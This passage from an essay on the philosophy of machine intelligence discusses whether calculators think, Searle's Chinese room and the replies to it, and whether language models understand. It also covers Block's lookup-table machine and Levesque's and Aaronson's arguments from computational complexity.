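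Another objection is that computers lack autonomy, the freedom to act on one's own, because they "can only do what we tell them." This resembles Lovelace's objection. Hauser asks how people know that they are free themselves. If they know it from an inner feeling, they cannot check whether anyone else has that feeling, and if the feeling is not good evidence, they cannot be sure even of their own freedom. A critic would also have to show that some human acts are free in a way that no computer's acts could be.

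Rapaport adds that people's physical make-up limits them too, and that calculators can do things their manuals do not mention. On many models, entering 3, pressing the multiplication key and then the equals key repeatedly gives 9, 27, 81 and so on. This counters the claim that a calculator's behaviour is completely predictable, but it is weak evidence of autonomy, because a user has to discover the trick and decide to use it.

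### Symbols and the things they stand for

Hauser takes the objection from intentionality more seriously. The philosopher John Searle, known for the Chinese room argument, holds that a computer's symbols are about something only for the people who use it. Hauser replies that this repeats the objection from consciousness unless Searle can point to an observable difference between people and computers.

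The philosopher Fred Dretske did propose such a difference in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), a lecture to the same association. The sight or sound of a dog can make a person think "dog", but a computer that stores the sentence "dogs are animals" has no such causal link to dogs. Dretske concluded that the word therefore means something to the person but nothing to the computer.

Hauser answers with the example of Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. If words needed direct links to sights and sounds, most of the words in her books would have meant little or nothing to her. Someone blind from birth can also know that fire engines are red and that colour is something sighted people see. Rapaport points out that Keller still had causal links to the world through touch. Her case shows that words can have meaning through indirect links, but not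 that they can have meaning without any links, and Hauser allows that some may be necessary.

Numbers are a harder case for Dretske because nobody can see the number two and it does not cause anything. Hauser suggests that Dretske could require a thinker to apply numerals to things by counting. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or how many times they carried a digit in a mental sum. Hauser concludes that Cal means numbers by its numerals as long as it can count key presses or repetitions of a step in its program.

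Rapaport objects that a pocket calculator cannot count these things. He proposes instead that Cal links the numerals on its keys and display to internal states that serve as numbers. He concedes that these states may be only numerals, but does not think this matters. It probably matters to Dretske's objection, because linking one set of symbols to another does not show that either set stands for anything.

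Dretske also wanted the meaning of a symbol to help explain what its user does. Beckermann (1989), in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, discusses Dretske's example of a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana. A brain state that occurs when the drug is near makes the tail move. Dretske denies that the dog believes marijuana is present, because the fact that the brain state means "marijuana" plays no part in causing the wagging. He thinks the meaning does contribute when a person smells the drug and gives a signal. Computers fail this requirement too. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, argues that they do not handle numerical information in the true sense, because information must matter to whatever is handling it.

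Beckermann thinks that even people would fail the requirement. He imagines a dog called Hasso that has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. If the owner decides to ring the bell only when it rains, the bell's meaning changes, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. A person who had not heard about the change would make the same mistake. Both act on the meaning they have learned to attach to the sign, and dogs can learn such meanings as well as people can. Cal differs from both because its makers built in its response to each key, so no experience will change what it does with a 2, whereas Hasso might stop running to the kitchen after enough rainy days without food.

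### Descartes's universal instrument and Hauser's laptop

The objection from unity is that an isolated skill is not thinking, however well a machine performs it. Descartes wrote in 1637 that reason is a "universal instrument" usable in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate device for each action. He is usually read as meaning that machines cannot imitate some kinds of human behaviour, though *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* disputes this reading. Dreyfus remarks in *What Computers Can't Do* that this claim about machines is plausible only if a machine has fairly few possible states, and a modern computer has an enormous number.

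Hauser considers a weaker requirement, that a thinker must have several connected mental abilities, which excludes Cal but not Helen Keller. But he imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do arithmetic by the same steps as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not, just because Sparky can also run other programs. Dretske himself had remarked that nobody denies a person's capacity to love because they can't do calculus. Hauser asks critics to say which other abilities a calculating thing needs, how many, and why.

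He also argues that Cal need not use the method people normally use. If a person who worked through Cal's steps by hand would be calculating, then Cal is calculating too. This is a good reason to accept that Cal calculates, but it does not show that the person would be doing nothing more than Cal does.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates, and argues that whether it thinks depends on how much "thinks" means. In a minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in this sense, but Rapaport finds this no more exciting than saying that a thermostat has beliefs, which he also accepts in a weak sense. In a maximal sense, a thing thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, suitably connected, which is roughly what passing the Turing test requires. Cal does not think in this sense, because it cannot set its own problems, interpret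 its answers or know what adding is.

Hauser appeals to his dictionary, whose definition of "think" includes judging, reasoning, intending and deciding. He takes any one of the listed activities to be enough for thinking. Rapaport answers that the definition as written requires all of them, and that a dictionary should carry no weight in a philosophical argument. Ordinary usage supports Hauser's reading, since a person who is only deciding what to have for lunch is thinking.

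In his rejoinder, Hauser denies that the word "think" has two senses. He argues that if thinking required passing the Turing test, cats, dogs and chimpanzees would not think. Rapaport had said that thinking comes in degrees, with calculators near one end and people at the other. Hauser replies that a difference of degree does not give a word a second meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense, and he believes that he and his cat likewise think in the same sense. He also argues that the minimal conclusion is not trivial, because Searle and Dretske reject even the claim that calculators really add.

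Hauser has the better argument about "thinks", but "intelligent" may work differently. A person with one penny has money in the same sense as a millionaire, yet is not rich. "Rich" excludes that person because it applies only above a rough threshold, not because it has a second meaning. If "thinks" is like "has money" and "intelligent" is like "rich", a calculator can think a little without being intelligent.

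Hauser later wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artificial intelligence, which defines intelligence as the capacity to think "extensively and well". How extensive thinking is depends on how varied its subjects and processes are, and Cal's vary very little. Hauser still prefers to call isolated machine abilities genuine intelligence, though of a low or piecemeal kind.

### Whether connected abilities explain the exclusion

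Saying that a calculator is not intelligent because it lacks connected abilities could be like saying that someone is not rich because they have little money. It explains how people use the word but not why the difference matters. Rapaport's version may also be circular. He denies that word processing is a mental ability without saying what makes an ability mental. If an ability is mental because thinking things have it, the definition relies on the idea of thinking that it is supposed to explain.

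The explanation is better if it includes how the abilities support each other. Suppose a shopper adds up three items costing about £2 each, forgets the decimal points and gets 615. If the shopper knows roughly what food costs, they will see that the total is wrong and add again. A calculator given the same numbers displays 615 and cannot detect the mistake. The shopper also decided that the problem called for addition, and knows what to do with the total.

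A child who adds well has usually learned such skills too, so a correct sum is evidence of more abilities in a child than in a calculator. The same would be true of Berkeley's adding dog. People can therefore judge a quick child and a quick calculator differently without applying a double standard.

A computer with many unconnected programs does little better than a calculator. Sparky might contain a diary, train times and a calculator, but none of these would work out that Sparky's owner is going to miss a train. Rapaport imagines an endlessly large office program whose parts share all their data, and says it might think. To match the shopper, the program would also have to choose the right part for a new problem and notice an absurd result. Some current AI agents do this when they use a calculator during a task and check whether the total is reasonable.

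Human abilities are not completely connected either. Rapaport mentions the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that parts of the mind work as separate modules. In one illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Connection is therefore a matter of degree, and neither Hauser nor Rapaport says how much of it intelligence requires.

### Whether a search engine knows or remembers

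Rapaport also considers simpler and simpler calculators. One can only add, and another can only add 2 and 3. A third, which he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a card with the sum 2 + 3 written on the front and the answer on the back. He then considers a book of mathematical tables and an encyclopedia. He is tempted to draw the line between devices that run programs and texts that contain information. That line would group a search engine with Cal, and the search engine's stored pages with the texts. But the distinction cannot depend on movement alone, since adding a motor to turn the card over would not make it a better candidate for thinking.

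Hauser's argument extends naturally to search engines: remembering is thinking, a search engine remembers, so a search engine thinks. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the engine finds a page that names Canberra. People can remember words without understanding them, as a singer does with a song in a foreign language. If that counts as remembering, Hauser's demand for consistency is some reason to say that the search engine remembers the words on the page.

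A search engine can return a page stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing that it is, just as a singer can sing a song without knowing what the words mean. Knowing a fact requires believing it. Retrieval requires only a match, so the engine would return a page naming Sydney if that page ranked higher.

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes Dretske's 1988 remark that only a system able to get things wrong has "something approximating meaning". If a search engine returns a page containing a false statement, the page's author has made the mistake about the world. The engine itself makes a mistake only if it ranks an unsuitable page too high, and even then its designers and users set the standard for what is suitable. At most, it can find an answer, as a librarian can find a book on any subject without having read it.

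A search engine also leaves facts unconnected. One page may give a composer's year of birth as 1810, and another may date the first performance of a concerto to 1830. Someone who knows both facts can work out that the composer was about 20 at the time. The search engine finds the two pages but does not subtract one year from the other. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but only after someone finds the years and enters them.

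## The Chinese room: correct answers without understanding

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a person who can answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. He used this case, the Chinese room, to argue that running the right program is never enough to make a computer understand anything.

Searle had in mind some programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story does not say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle used the term "strong AI"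 for the view that a computer with the right program has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

### Inside the room

Searle tests strong AI by imagining that he does the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese. Alone in a locked room, he receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call his rules a program and the characters he hands back answers.

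In time the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers just as well. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. He does everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concludes that the computer would not understand the stories either.

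The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several forerunners of the idea. In 1948 Turing wrote about a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. De Prony's workers were a real-life case, although they knew that they were working with numbers.

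### Adding machines that "know how" to add

People say that an adding machine "knows how" to add and subtract but not divide, and that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle regards both remarks as metaphors. People make tools for their own purposes, so they find it natural to describe the tools as having purposes and knowledge. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees: he understands English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. But he says his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". He says Schank's computer also understands nothing, rather than having a partial understanding like his of German.

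Searle does not argue for this verdict on adding machines. John McCarthy had written in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answers that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats and adding machines do not, and that a theory denying this is false. Hauser would call that an assumption, the same one he wanted critics to defend.

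The room can supply the missing defence if the task inside it is arithmetic. Suppose a woman has never seen the digits 0 to 9 and does not know that they stand for numbers. She follows a sheet that lists which shape to write under each pair of shapes and when to carry a mark to the next column. The sheet needs only 200 entries, 100 for the possible pairs and 100 for the same pairs with a carried mark. She could turn 34,957 and 70,764 into 105,721 without knowing that she had added them. This version is easier to accept than Searle's because anyone could write the sheet in an afternoon, whereas his rule book is imaginary. But Hauser can reply that the woman calculates, as his pocket calculator does, and that calculating does not require understanding.

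### From form to meaning

Searle later put the argument into premises, which he set out in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

- Computer programs are formal. Their rules apply to symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
- Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
- Form is not the same thing as content and is not enough to produce it.
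- Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room supports the premise that form alone is not enough to give symbols meaning. For further support, Searle imagines that he treats the characters in the room as chess moves, while someone at the window takes them for stock-market predictions. The rules fit all these interpretations, so he infers that they cannot by themselves give the characters one meaning.

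Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines. He allows that silicon chips might also produce thought, but only if they had the same relevant causal powers as brains. He argues that a program alone could not give them those powers, just as a computer simulation of digestion does not digest pizza.

Whether the comparison with digestion is fair depends on what kind of thing thinking is. A computer that simulates a stomach doesn't digest anything, but one that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Addition seems to meet this condition and digestion does not. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding meets it.

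### The main replies

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the paper and the stores of characters, understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know which character means "hamburger".

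David Cole, among others, thinks this misses the point. If people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that nobody does. Cole has found a gap in the argument, but he has not shown that anyone understands the questions, since a character in a novel can also have a height and a breakfast without understanding anything.

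Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have links to real hamburgers. Searle replies that these critics concede that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he knows none of this and just has more squiggles to match. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling characters may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, which does not show that every link would fail. If meaning needs causal connections, as Dretske held, a robot would be a better candidate for understanding than a calculator.

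The brain simulator reply imagines a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In Searle's answer, the man works a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and opens valves as the rules direct until the correct Chinese comes out. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Here he relies on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand, whereas in the original room he could report that he himself understood nothing. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that if surgeons replaced someone's brain cells one by one with chips that did the same job, the person would go on talking exactly as before but, on Searle's view, would at some point stop meaning anything by it.

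Finally, critics ask how Searle knows that other people understand, if not by their behaviour, which a computer could match. He answers that his argument is about what understanding is, not how anyone detects it, and that a program could behave the same way without understanding. This may be true, but it makes it hard to explain how understanding evolved. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could do everything equally well, selection could not have favoured creatures that understood.

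Philosophers still disagree about all of these exchanges. The thought experiment is good evidence that a person can carry out a procedure without knowing what it is for, but much weaker evidence that nothing else in the room could understand Chinese.

### Dennett on slow thinking

A man leafing through a rule book would take a very long time to answer a question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that this slowness matters because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

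Dennett compares two machines that run the same program. One is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same answers, but if the fast machine detects an approaching car in one second, the slow machine needs more than eleven days. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks people might reasonably say that only that machine has a mind.

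Dennett argues that intelligence must be fast enough to keep up with events, but he does not claim that raw speed creates a mind. The slow machine would do just as well in a world that had slowed down by the same factor, and both machines also need the right program. His argument therefore gives no reason to call a fast calculator intelligent, since a calculator already keeps up with its user and would gain no new ability from a faster chip.

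Dennett also guessed that only living brain tissue might be fast enough. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, had put the brain's rate at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 100,000 times that of the parallel computers then available. Dennett was ready to bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it. The fastest supercomputers now exceed Sejnowski's figure about a thousandfold, and language models on silicon chips converse without noticeable delay. Dennett was therefore wrong about conversation, though robots with C3PO's all-round competence don't exist yet.

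The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, arguing that extreme slowness does not rule out thought. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who met aliens that processed information a thousand times faster would not conclude that humans had never understood their own languages. Dennett has the better case about practical intelligence, but Maudlin has the better case about understanding, since a student who needs a week to follow a proof may understand it as well as one who needs an hour.

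### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, use speed in a different way. They imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. As proof, he waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, and the room stays dark.

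Maxwell was right that the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for a human eye to detect them. The critic assumes that what he cannot see is not there, and Churchland and Churchland think that Searle makes the same mistake about symbols. They object that he assumes, without knowing, that form is not enough for content, and that this assumption already contains nearly all of his conclusion.

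They still agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese. They think it works in the wrong way and that a machine organised more like a brain would have a better chance of understanding. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the comparison further and argued that Searle had slowed the computation so much that people no longer recognised it as understanding.

Even if Pinker is right, the luminous room shows only that an intuition about a slow process can be wrong. It does not establish that the intuition about the Chinese room is wrong, or that speed causes understanding. Physicists can explain why a faster oscillation produces visible light, but no comparable theory explains how faster addition would produce understanding.

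Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no effect except to lead to the next step of the program. But a running program is a physical process too. Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake, because recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly.

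### Why the calculator is dismissed and the chatbot disputed

If Searle's argument succeeds, it applies to every program. He writes that the difference between simulating a mental process and having one matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst, and that the computer doesn't "even get started" in either case. On this view, neither a calculator nor a chatbot understands anything, so the argument cannot explain why most people dismiss the calculator at once but disagree about the chatbot.

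The elementary steps cannot explain it either. A language model works by adding and multiplying, so a person could in principle run one with pencil and paper. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word, which would take a person over 60,000 years at ten seconds per operation without a break. That person would carry out the same kinds of steps as a pocket calculator, and would understand the conversation no better than Searle does in his room.

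Searle gives part of an explanation in his answer to a further reply, which combines a robot body with a simulated brain. He admits that people would find it "irresistible" to credit such a robot with real thoughts if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing more about it. He thinks they would stop once they learned that it ran a formal program. Talking with a chatbot can lead people to the same judgement, and they then disagree about whether knowing how it works is a reason to abandon it. A calculator never prompts this judgement, because it does only one kind of thing.

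Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, separate the two devices more clearly by defining computational intelligence as the ability to learn, from data or observations, how to solve a specific task efficiently and accurately. A system can do this without understanding the task, so they see no need to credit present machines with understanding to explain the machines' behaviour. They deny that older expert systems, which apply rules people have typed in, behave intelligently, because these systems can solve only tasks that someone has coded.

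A calculator fails to meet the definition for the same reason, while a language model meets it. The distinction is between two kinds of competent performance, and it would hold even if neither device understood anything. The definition is broad enough to also cover an email filter that learns to recognise spam, which few people would call intelligent without some qualification. Any definition that matched ordinary use would have to include a wider range of tasks.

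### Understanding, consciousness and moral status

Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion as a claim about "consciousness or intentionality". Dennett had argued long before that consciousness was the real subject, because the story depends entirely on what it is like to be the man in the room. Hauser suspected something similar.

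The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly say 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If you understood the actual question, then understanding is not the same as the feeling that normally accompanies it. If you didn't understand it, your correct answer came from a process you were not aware of, much as a calculator's does.

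Whether a program is intelligent is a separate question from whether it understands. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, an essay published in 2026, uses the Chinese room to describe the limits of symbol manipulation, but explicitly says that this does not rule out machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence. Someone can accept everything Searle says about meaning and still call a program intelligent because of the problems it solves.

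These differences affect how people ought to treat machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only rational individuals can suffer harms such as betrayal, and only sentient ones, those that feel, can suffer pain. A machine that understood nothing could not be betrayed. Its lack of understanding would not rule out pain, though, since newborn babies understand no language and can suffer.

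If the argument concerns consciousness, it bears directly on pain, but Searle wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. He was denying the claim of strong AI that a computer with the right program must have a mind. He also considered whether a computer's hardware might give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He thought the idea scientifically out of the question, but added that the Chinese room was not meant to refute it. Anyone who uses the room to show that a chatbot has no moral status therefore needs another argument that the chatbot does not feel.

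### The room and language models

Researchers are "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Much of the sceptical case comes from Searle by way of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad argued that for the words to mean anything, some of them must connect to things outside language.

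Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models in 2020. In their example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and cannot help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

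Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example's prediction about performance was wrong. Searle's argument does not depend on machines giving wrong answers, because the man in his room answers everything correctly. Many models now also learn from images, which makes them slightly more like the robot with a camera, but Searle would reply that they merely receive more symbols.

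In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. One possible objection is that speakers can borrow meanings from others. A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people know the difference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that such borrowing can replace the missing intentions. They accept that readers can gain knowledge from what a model writes. People can likewise gain knowledge from the figures on a calculator's display, whether or not the calculator understands them.

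Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models' words do have meaning, because words get their meaning from use within a practice that has rules, and training with feedback brings models into such practices. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a model does not treat the feedback as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. It describes a model's apparent grasp of meaning as inherited from the people who wrote its training text, which is close to the complaint that a search engine owes its breadth to the pages people wrote. But children also get their words from other people, so inheritance alone cannot be the objection. The difference would have to lie in what children can do with the words, such as check them against the world.

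*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats the dispute as secondary to the question of where meaning arises when people and models exchange words. The models' statements do not help settle the dispute. In 2024, ChatGPT said that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle it agreed that it did not truly understand meaning, and its training shaped both answers.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding", which has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It cites a 2023 proposal by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of oneself and of things in the world. A calculator that displays 615 for a basket of food doesn't meet this standard because it has no model of food, prices or shoppers, as its designers can confirm from the circuit diagram. Nobody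 has a comparable diagram of what a language model has learned, so researchers have to look for internal models by experiment.

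## Lookup tables and the cost of computation

A device's size can be evidence of how it works, even without a diagram of its insides. A small device that correctly answers an enormous number of different questions cannot be storing all the answers. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this idea while arguing about an imaginary machine that does store them all.

### Block's machine

Shannon and McCarthy sketched a machine in 1956 that looks up its replies in a dictionary. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used a more detailed version to attack the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

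Block starts with all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. Their number is finite because people can type only so many strings of letters in that time. A huge team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

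The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares this with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly until someone discovers the method.

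This is Block's case for psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. A person and a machine could give equally sensible replies in every possible conversation even though only the person was thinking. Psychologism allows intelligent beings to work in different ways. Block imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He excludes only some kinds of process, such as a very simple search through an enormous memory.

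He also does not think that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. He adds that his table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. The table is therefore unintelligent mainly because it does so little with what it stores, not because programmers supplied its replies.

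A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This is hard to accept if "behaviour" means the words on the screen, which could match a person's, but ordinary descriptions of behaviour often imply something about its cause. Block remarks elsewhere that the motions of throwing might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to shake off ants. If playing back a recorded sentence does not count as answering a question, the two sides largely agree about the machine, and their dispute is over what to call behaviour.

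Block also considered whether the machine could physically exist. He supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the definition, as with Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary. Someone judging whether a real machine is intelligent can still rule out that it works this way, because a machine that did could not be built.

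### Adding twenty numbers

Hector Levesque's main point in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) is the size of the table. He replaces the Chinese room with a room for sums, in which a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and after using all twenty numbers finds the total printed there. Levesque says this person is looking up sums, not adding.

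A ten-digit number can take 10<sup>10</sup> values, so there are 10<sup>200</sup> possible lists of twenty such numbers, and Book A needs an entry for each. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> answers.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10-by-10 table of digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, adding each digit to a running total and carrying. Ten columns of twenty digits require 200 digit additions. Levesque's instructions divide each addition into three simpler steps, so the person consults the table 600 times. At five seconds per lookup, that takes 50 minutes.

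| Ten-digit numbers on the list | Entries in the full table | Digit additions by the school method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 20 |
| 3 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 30 |
| 20 | 10<sup>200</sup> | 200 |
| 21 | 10<sup>210</sup> | 210 |

Each extra number multiplies the size of the full table by ten billion but adds only ten steps to the school method. The table grows exponentially, so its size is multiplied by a fixed factor whenever the problem grows by one unit. The number of steps in the school method grows polynomially, so it stays below some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>.

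The difference between *n*<sup>2</sup> and 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps may not matter for small problems. When *n* is 10, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 100 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 1,024. When *n* is 100, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 but 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps in about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle an *n* of only about 110.

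Computer scientists usually call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the labels can mislead, since a method that takes *n*<sup>10000</sup> steps is polynomial but useless. In practice, though, the labels have usually matched what computers can and cannot do.

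### Why a small device needs a method

Suppose a sealed box the size of a paperback gives the right total for any list of twenty ten-digit numbers, without outside help. The box is too small to contain Book A, which lists every answer. It might store some of the answers, but even if it stored 10<sup>20</sup> of them, the chance that it had the one for a random list would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>. After a few correct answers to random lists, a tester can be practically certain that the box computes them. Levesque argues that it must take the numbers apart, do something with the parts and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however odd, if it worked for lists of any length or could easily be extended to them.

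The box can be small because sums follow a pattern. If the 10<sup>200</sup> answers were random numbers, no small device could produce them all, because it would have to store the full list.

Someone can use a table and still be adding. A person could treat each pair of digits as a single symbol and memorise a 100-by-100 table, which would be the school method with bigger digits. But Levesque denies that someone knows how to add if they can only look up the total of two ten-digit numbers in one step. That lookup would not help them with a third number or an eleventh digit. He thinks people normally expect "general competence" from someone who can add, and Book B needs perhaps one more page to deal with lists of any length.

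Levesque uses the addition example to argue against Searle, who supposed that he could memorise the rule book for Chinese and still not know the language. In Levesque's view, anyone who memorised a rule book that could really exist would learn Chinese, just as anyone who memorised Book B would learn to add. They might not realise that what they had learned was addition, just as Bob may speak French without knowing that it is Alice's first language.

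The comparison is good evidence that no table could produce unrestricted Chinese conversation, which is far more complicated than a sum. It is weaker evidence that someone who followed a workable rule book would know what the characters meant, because the woman in the previous section could add by matching shapes without knowing that the shapes stood for numbers.

In 2007, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated the physical limit on how many bits anyone could ever store. According to Levesque, even Shieber's highest estimates are well below what Book A needs.

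### What it takes to pass the Turing test

Aaronson separates whether a program that passed the Turing test would really think from whether anyone could write such a program. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could match human insight. Aaronson replies that people judge each other to be conscious after exchanging very little information, at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits on a generous estimate. A finite table could therefore list every possible conversation history with a suitable next reply, and a computer could in principle pass the test by looking up its replies. So the theory of what computers can compute at all does not show that they must fail the test. The serious question is how much time, memory and program text they would need to pass it.

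A critic could conjecture that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program could be much more efficient than the lookup table. In 2011, Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this conjecture and little hope of proving it even if it were true.

Language models have since made the conjecture hard to believe. As described earlier, GPT-4.5 passed for human in conversations of up to fifteen minutes. In the standard design, the computation a model needs is polynomial, growing at most roughly with the square of the text's length. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers fits into about 200 gigabytes, whereas Block's table would need around 10<sup>1500</sup> recordings.

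Aaronson also discusses a reply to Searle based on the program's size. He names Block, Levesque, Shieber and the computer scientist Ian Parberry among those who had already considered the resources needed to pass the Turing test. According to this reply, Searle's story leads people to imagine a program as simple as a giant table, which would understand nothing but is a fiction. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, we would have to suppose that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason to explain how it passed with so few resources.

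Aaronson finds this reply "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position on such a weighty question. If the reply is correct, a lookup table and a compact program could give identical answers, yet only the program would be sentient, and it would be sentient because its use of resources grew polynomially.

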